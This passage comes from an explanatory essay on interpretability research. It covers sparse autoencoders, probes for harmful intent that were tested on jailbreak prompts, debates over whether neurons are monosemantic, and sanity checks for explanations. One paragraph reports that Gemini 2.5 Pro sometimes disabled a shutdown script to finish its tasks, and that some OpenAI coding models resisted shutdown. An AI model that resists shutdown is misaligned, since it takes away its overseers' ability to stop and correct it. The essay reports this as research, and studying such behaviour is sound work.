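Sceptics also point to the field's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 paper in which the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to share a clear pattern. The pattern disappeared with a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-weight model involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

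The most detailed evidence comes from a test of sparse autoencoders that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so the researchers chose a task with answers anyone could score. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

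Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

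One detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. The others used the strengths of one or more autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected the feature-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and similar ones, and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors using a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further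 on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the vectors that the autoencoder had rebuilt. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe trained on the original vectors on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some information about harmful intent.

Autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too.

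*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. Detectors based on autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Standard methods could also find flaws in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong standard method for comparison.

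Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority, though they did not consider any single negative result decisive. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly. Detection is also a different task from explanation, since a probe can score 0.999 without explaining why Gemma chose a particular word. But the result weakens the case for explanations built from autoencoder features.

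Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a 2025 essay by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, gives several counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that outperformed its rivals. Anthropic's diagnosis of the Russian replies is a more recent success. But none of these cases required a complete explanation, so they don't show that one is possible.

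### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, summarised his new view as a warning that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues set out an alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

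They give several reasons for changing course. Autoencoders still make large errors, and bigger ones keep finding concepts that smaller ones left in the error terms. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate and hide what it normally did. Modern systems also write long chains of thought and use tools over many turns, so producing an answer now takes far more computation.

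Nanda and colleagues suspect that some readable structure accounts for the main influences on a network's behaviour, and that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. They are willing to leave the messy part unexplained. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, but they no longer think it is necessary. They concede that they may just be giving up.

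Their alternative is to judge a method by a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and using complex ones only if those fail. For example, they studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

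This explains the behaviour without describing any neurons, and changing the prompt tested the explanation. The explanation may not hold for other models, since some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave a more favourable account of sparse autoencoders than the harmful-intent test alone suggests. He said they work well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need hypotheses, but simple methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Someone asking why a model used an odd metaphor often has no hypothesis, so autoencoders may be more useful for that question than for detecting harmful intent.

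Some researchers think judging methods by tasks has a drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the work that survives will be whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can also measure understanding, for example if researchers have to predict the result of an experiment.

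### Answering only the question asked

A partial explanation can still answer a narrow question accurately. To explain why a model wrote "thief" instead of "river", a researcher needs only the influences that affected the gap between the two words' scores. In a 36-layer model, 72 contributions add up to most of that gap. Suppose "thief" led by 1.0, with three contributions adding 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and everything else together subtracting 0.2. Naming those three would give a short and nearly complete answer. If each of the 72 had added about 0.014 instead, no short list would explain most of the gap.

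There is evidence of both patterns so far. Lindsey and colleagues explained some outputs through a few groups of features, but even a pruned graph could contain hundreds of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic than the sceptics. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that such explanations should be open to refutation.

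A reader commenting on Gao's essay raised a harder problem: nobody can be certain of the answer to even one question without knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. Experiments partly avoid this problem because they run the whole model. When swapping Texas for California changed the answer to the Dallas prompt, everything else in Claude was running too, so the result is good evidence about that prompt, though the explanation could still fail on another.

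*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes having a machine work through the detail, such as an assistant trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers people's questions using only that list. People could test the answers without having to understand the whole model.

### What would count against each view

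A readable explanation that could stand in for a whole model would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Gao describes a test in which researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, then check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind in Gao's field.

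Gao still sees progress. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (separate units within the attention step) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in new models they had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if accurate explanations of even such small models had to be almost as complicated as the models themselves.

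The pragmatists would have to reconsider if simple methods passed their tests but then failed on newer models in ways that a fuller explanation had predicted. They would also have to reconsider if reverse-engineering began to beat simple methods on measurable tasks, which Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome. Partial explanations would be worth much less if they held up in experiments on one prompt but regularly failed when someone reworded it slightly.

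## Whether a network has parts that can be read one at a time

Much of the pessimism about explaining whole networks rests on the belief that single neurons have no clear meaning. If each neuron mixes unrelated things, researchers must first untangle the network with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, and they then read an imperfect copy of it. Nick Cammarata had helped to spread this belief, but he rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He now thinks that most neurons in modern models have one main job that a person can recognise.

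If Cammarata is right, an explanation of "Time is a thief" could name neurons in the model itself, such as one that responds to burglary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his essay a working hypothesis.

### The cat and car neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made a standard example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron had learned to respond to both even though, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature.

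Superposition may explain why a single neuron responds to both cats and cars. If the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own, many other pairs that rarely occur together would have worked as well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from the particular pair.

Cammarata had seen the neuron's grid of images hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape shared by different kinds of object.

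"V shape" explains the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it predicts what else the neuron should respond to and what it should ignore. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" may not fit perfectly, since AISafety.info's description of the neuron also mentions cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. The neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that it detects both.

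Cammarata withdrew a second piece of evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in an unused combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of the same kind.

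Another problem was that researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. He trained a version with later architectural improvements, introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If networks pack unrelated things together when they have too few neurons, the small versions' neurons should have mixed unrelated things the most. The finding is his best evidence against superposition in image models, although it comes from one family of networks and he judged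 the neurons' meanings himself.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

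Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed a pair of letters with an unrelated phrase, because the connection is clear only with "diy" in between. Each step extends the neuron to something similar in spelling or meaning to what it already detects, but the end of a chain can look nothing like its beginning. Under superposition, the things a neuron detects need not be connected by such a chain.

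Cammarata and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He says that these neurons also began responding to related features, not random ones.

Some apparent mixtures come from the tools that researchers use. An automated tool listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron that also responded to the *Titanic*. The neuron was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it looked only at the text before each token. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes another case, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found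 "pr" again.

These cases show that a careful person can sometimes find a connection that a tool missed. But a person who keeps looking may also find a connection between things the network grouped by chance, because almost any two ideas are related in some way. A few examples can't show how often that happens, so the counts from larger samples matter a lot.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable

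In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. By its most generous measure, it found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable. In his new essay, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

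Mowshowitz, who calls the essay great work if it checks out, points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The model, the unit and the test all changed. A later count, reported by Hindustan Times, at least used GPT-2 XL again:

| Model | What the researchers counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | About 307,000 neurons | A short description accounts for over half the variation in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
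| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the count behind the 2023 figure: GPT-4's short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in responses for only 5,203 neurons. The test was demanding because a description had to account for how strongly the neuron responded across many tokens, including its weak responses.

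A neuron could fail that test and still have one main job. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text about the sea, a neuron activates at 10 on two mentions of the *Titanic*, at 2 on 200 words about other ships and voyages, and at 0 on the rest. Someone looking at its strongest activations would label it "Titanic" and count it as having one job. But even if that label predicts both strong activations perfectly, it explains only about 22 per cent of the variance, because most of the variation comes from the 200 weaker responses.

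Cammarata acknowledges that counting weak activations changes the result considerably, mainly by adding related things, such as steam engines for the *Titanic* neuron. When he looked more closely at small sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure because early reviewers wanted one, but warns against treating it as precise.

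Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units can also raise the share of units that respond to only one thing. If a neuron responds to theft when its activation is positive and to water when it is negative, each unit passes this test even though the neuron responds to both. A later layer that uses the neuron has to handle both meanings.

The GPT-2 XL sample rules out a difference between models as the reason for the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. With 500 neurons, sampling error would typically move the 70 per cent figure by no more than about 4 points either way, far too little to explain the rise. Better tools and the easier test probably each account for some of it, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

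IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* said the technical companion paper was still to come, and Head Topics noted that the research had not been peer reviewed. Cammarata reports similar results for very large models, including Kimi K3, and the essay promises more detail on them in the companion paper.

### What counts as one meaning

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

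The field has no agreed definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a conference paper, lists five criteria that researchers use and argues that a unit can meet one while failing another. The cat and car neuron is a good illustration:

| Criterion | Does the cat and car neuron meet it? |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Yes, if V shapes are a coherent set |
| It reliably detects one concept | Unclear without testing many V shapes, including any that it misses |
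| A short description covers its behaviour | Mostly, with cat legs as a possible exception |
| It has a single causal role in the computation | Unclear without studying what later neurons do with it |
| Nobody can split it into smaller components | Probably not, since it covers cats, cars and much else |

Cammarata mostly judges whether a neuron has a single meaning by whether a person can see why the things that activate it belong together. One of his examples is a neuron for the righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. A sentence can describe that neuron, but a stricter judge might count the bargain and the righteousness as two meanings.

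Researchers using other procedures get different answers. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small conditions and group them by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, a version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron. But the method is designed to find separate groups, and these may still be related. It might well put "diy" and "do it yourself" in one group and "iy" in another, where Cammarata would see a single neuron that had grown.

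*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that such judgments depend on the inputs, the procedure and how finely the judge divides meanings. It therefore avoids a fixed definition and measures each neuron's selectivity, or how narrow a range of things it responds to. It predicts that as models grow, selectivity will increase more in neurons that have close counterparts in other models than in the rest. An average across all neurons could hide this difference.

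Cammarata replies that the exact number of meanings a neuron has matters much less than why they share a neuron. He would treat two or three meanings in one neuron as a group, because there is presumably a reason the network groups them. This answers the complaint about counting, but it makes his claim harder to refute, because critics now have to show that a neuron's meanings are unrelated, not just that it has several.

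### From labelled neurons to an explained word

Even perfect labels would not explain how neurons work together to produce a word. Nanda worries that people could understand part of what a neuron does but could not be sure they understood all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, but neither label would reveal the plan.

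Small errors in labelling also add up. If the choice of "thief" depends on 20 neurons and each neuron's label has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 labels are right is about 12 per cent. If each label has a 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 54 per cent.

Cammarata thinks the labels will help correct one another, like the answers in a crossword. A researcher who thinks a neuron detects theft can check which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones it affects. If the earlier ones respond to rivers, the label is probably wrong. Errors in the labels would then not be independent, and each new label would make the next one easier. He also expects larger models to be easier to read in one respect, because each neuron responds to a narrower range of things. All this depends on someone labelling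 a large share of a network that may have millions of neurons. Cammarata also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that studying a network's own neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs.

Independent work also supports using neurons to trace outputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, so listing the neurons that matter to an output doesn't require a longer list than listing the features. They used this to build a method for tracing circuits through neurons, which avoids the errors that a second network introduces. A short list of neurons explains an output only if someone can say what those neurons do, so this result and Cammarata's complement each other.

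A neuron might also respond to two things because it computes how they combine. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party". The neuron might distinguish fashionable lateness to a party from lateness to a meeting, which would be a problem. Claflin added a component to a sparse autoencoder to capture combinations of features, which reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error by 41 per cent on a model with 3 billion weights. Most of the gain came from simple sums of features, which Claflin admits a much larger autoencoder might have learned without the added component. The part that could represent interactions, such as the one between "late" and "party", contributed much less.

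Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there could still be superposition in the rest of the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons having several meanings. For example, suppose that 1,000 neurons, each with one meaning, all add their results to a vector of 100 numbers. At most 100 directions in that vector can be at right angles to one another, so if the meanings are all different, some of them must overlap there. Language models have this arrangement. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far more than the number of values in the residual stream they write to.

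Cammarata's evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that networks pack unrelated things into single neurons, and it bears less on how they store information between layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field dated November 2026, still calls superposition in language models a hypothesis. It also notes that many of the features researchers have extracted come much closer than individual neurons to having one meaning.

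### Meanings that lie on a curve

A network may represent some concepts in several dimensions of its activations, for example as a circle, rather than in one neuron or along one direction. The idea that directions represent meaning goes back to work on word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". Olah has written that research by Engels and colleagues on features with several dimensions made him reconsider what this idea should mean.

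Hours on a clock make a simple case. Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent the time and places the hours around a circle:

> 12 o'clock = (0, 1)   3 o'clock = (1, 0)   6 o'clock = (0, −1)   9 o'clock = (−1, 0)

The other hours lie between these points, so 2 o'clock is (0.87, 0.5) and 4 o'clock is (0.87, −0.5). To add three hours, the model rotates the point a quarter turn. This takes 10 o'clock to 1 o'clock without a special rule for passing 12.

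A neuron that fires when the first number is above 0.6 would respond to 2, 3 and 4 o'clock. Three similar neurons could cover 5 to 7, 8 to 10, and 11 to 1. Each would have one function and an accurate label, so all four would pass Cammarata's test. But the labels leave out the circle, and without it nobody could explain how the model gets from 10 to 1.

The shape also matters for interventions. A researcher who wants to change 3 o'clock gradually into 9 o'clock can move the point around the circle, through hours such as 4, 5 and 6. If the point moved in a straight line instead, it would be at (0, 0) halfway, which doesn't represent any time.

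Real models appear to contain structures like this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, which is a circle stretched along a line. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* calls the study of such shapes neural geometry and presents it as a way to control models more precisely. Its opening example is a small model trained on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a program must drive a car up a hill. The car's position changes smoothly, so a curve would represent it more naturally than separate features for "near the bottom" and "near the top".

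Curves make it harder to explain a model by listing its parts. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, another Alignment Forum post, traces the hope of doing so to two assumptions, that each feature is a direction and that each unit has one meaning. If both held, a large enough catalogue would describe the whole model. In the clock example, a catalogue would list every hour and still leave out the relationship that the model uses. How much this matters for ordinary prose is uncertain. Numbers and hours have a natural order, but it isn't obvious what curve, if any, would connect "thief", "river" and "weaver" as metaphors for time.

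### What would settle the dispute

The simplest missing comparison is a rerun of the 2023 test with today's tools. Researchers could write new descriptions for the 500 neurons in the GPT-2 XL sample, then count how many capture more than half of the variance on text that the describer has not seen. A result near 70 per cent would mean that the older tools were the main reason for the low share in 2023. If the share stayed close to 1.7 per cent, the looser criterion would explain most of the rise.

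Another experiment could test whether the things a neuron responds to are grouped for a reason. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights should have similar groupings if neurons come to respond to related things, and different ones if the groupings are arbitrary. Judges could also compare real groupings with random ones, without knowing which were which, to show how often people find a connection where none exists.

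To establish that the labels explain what a model writes, researchers would have to predict its outputs from the neuron descriptions alone, which neither experiment would do. They could apply Gao's replacement test to the neurons and see whether the model still chose "thief". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports success on a narrower problem. In models trained so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections, researchers found small, understandable circuits that were enough to produce some simple behaviours. Cammarata's claim is about ordinary models, in which a neuron can have thousands of connections.

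The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of someone who had read only the prompt. After a paragraph about a burglary, anyone might guess that the model will compare time to a thief. A fairer test would use cases in which the output is hard to guess from the prompt, or have people predict what the model will write after researchers switch off a particular neuron.

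## How to tell a true explanation from a plausible one

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

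*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that common methods for explaining AI can find explanations even where there is nothing to explain. In its simplest example, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe trained on the activations could tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

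Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. The activations do contain information about sentiment, all of which comes from the sentence itself. A network with random weights still turns the same text into the same activations every time, so the activations keep some trace of the word "awful", and the probe learns to detect it.

### Comparing a model with random ones

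One remedy is to run the same analysis on many networks with the same design and random weights, then count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

> p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, a result passes the 5 per cent threshold only if at most four of them match the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to probes for sentiment. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed.

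A further experiment used a small Pythia model and a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned some geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

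Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, but were lower for the random versions of the smallest.

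Heap and colleagues also tried replacing the input for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that good scores can come just from a word having the same input each time. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. "The word *thief*" might be an accurate label for such a feature, even though the network had learned nothing about thieves. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find something real in trained models, but argue that high average scores can't establish it.

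Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and put the randomness in the autoencoder. They kept either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them random, or close to random, and let the rest of the autoencoder train. On standard tests, these restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| What the test measured | Fully trained | Partly random |
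|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well written descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because interventions are supposed to guard against explanations that merely look right. A successful edit shows that the chosen features can change the output, but in this test, features with largely random parts could change it too.

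### Many circuits for one answer

Even in a fully trained network, several explanations can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might produce the answer by itself. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

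Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logical steps, such as AND or OR, that fitted their activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, because the evidence can't single out one answer.

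An invented network shows how the same activations can support two readings. It has inputs *a* and *b*, and two of its neurons compute:

> P = 1 + 2a − b   Q = 1 − a + 2b

The rest of the network takes a third of the gap between P and Q and rounds it to 0 or 1.

| a, b | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To read this as logic, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". With a cut-off of 2.5, P is on only when *a* alone is 1, Q is on only when *b* alone is 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. With a cut-off of 0.5, P is off only when *b* alone is 1, Q is off only when *a* alone is 1, and the output is 1 unless both neurons are on. These are two different algorithms, and both fit every row of the table.

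An intervention that sets P to 3 shows that both explanations are wrong. When both inputs are 0, the gap becomes 2 and the output rounds to 1, but "not both are on" predicts 0. When both inputs are 1, the gap becomes 1 and the output rounds to 0, but "either is on" predicts 1.

Interventions don't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons in the network that could carry out each step. They tested every candidate by replacing activations with values from other inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to neurons that passed every check, including some for each algorithm.

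As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. A language model has to perform far more tasks with its neurons, which might limit the number of possible explanations, but nobody can list all the circuits in a model that size to check.

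Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced what those layers did on the training images. So the problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of neurons, though this one is still tiny compared with a language model.

### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

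If an autoencoder recovers the features a model really uses, a second one trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other autoencoder on two measures, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared, compared with 42 per cent for a small Pythia model. Across nine autoencoders for that Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

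Features that only one autoencoder found could still have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the second autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent features, so part of the disagreement comes from the autoencoder's design.

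Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, under a somewhat looser matching rule. Most features came back almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features also mattered less. Deleting them did little harm to the rebuilt activations, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

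The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with grids laid at different angles, without either grid being the only correct one. A researcher who bases an explanation on one feature can at least train a second autoencoder and check whether the feature reappears.

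### From matching examples to steering

Tests differ in how many false explanations they can catch. Here they are from weakest to strongest, applied to the claim that a model wrote "thief" because of a feature for theft:

| Test | What a researcher would do |
|---|---|
| Matching examples | Check that the feature is active in passages about theft |
| Ablation | Switch the feature off and see whether "thief" becomes less likely |
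| Steering | Switch it on in a text without theft and see whether "thief" becomes more likely |
| Predicting new cases | Use the explanation to predict outputs for prompts that played no part in forming it |
| Recovering a planted cause | Train a model to write "thief" for a known reason and see whether the method finds that reason |

Checking a feature's label against examples can rule out a bad label, but the network may never use the feature to choose a word. Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random weights also pass this test easily.

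Ablation tests whether the output depends on the feature, but a backup can hide the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the simplest case. A network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off one neuron changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although switching off both always makes the output 0.

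McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Suppose a mention of a burglary, which activates a theft feature, and a memorised proverb would each be enough to make a model write "thief". If a researcher switched off the theft feature, the model would still write "thief", and the researcher might wrongly reject a correct explanation.

Keeping only one part of the network causes the opposite mistake. A and B can each reproduce every output alone, so each looks like a complete explanation. They are also equally simple, so we can't choose between them by picking the simpler one.

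In this network, steering can show that both neurons lead to the output. When the input is 0, the output should be 0, but setting either A or B to 1 changes it to 1. In a large model, though, the backup may operate only on certain prompts, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which interventions would expose it.

The main weakness of steering is that it can make a model do something through a pathway it doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention can activate a pathway that was dormant on the original prompt, and so lead to a false explanation of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied, as Méloux and colleagues report, that such an explanation can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. Both points can be right, but someone asking why the model wrote "thief" wants to know which pathway it actually used.

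Replacing an activation with one the model produced on another prompt, as in the swap of Texas for California, helps because it is less likely to put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The size and reliability of the effect also matter. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, which supports the explanation that the model planned its rhyme but leaves room for other influences.

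### Predicting new cases

An explanation that fits one prompt may fail on the next, so a stronger test is to use it to predict results before seeing them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes such a test from a study called Pando, which uses models trained to follow known rules about whether to buy a car. One language model receives 10 of the trained model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then proposes a rule. Another language model applies that rule to 90 further cases, and its accuracy is the tool's score.

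If all 10 decisions fit the rule "buy if the price is below 20,000 dollars", a reader could guess the rule without any tool. The procedure therefore includes methods that infer the rule from the decisions or look it up from similar cases. A tool gets credit only for how much it outperforms these methods.

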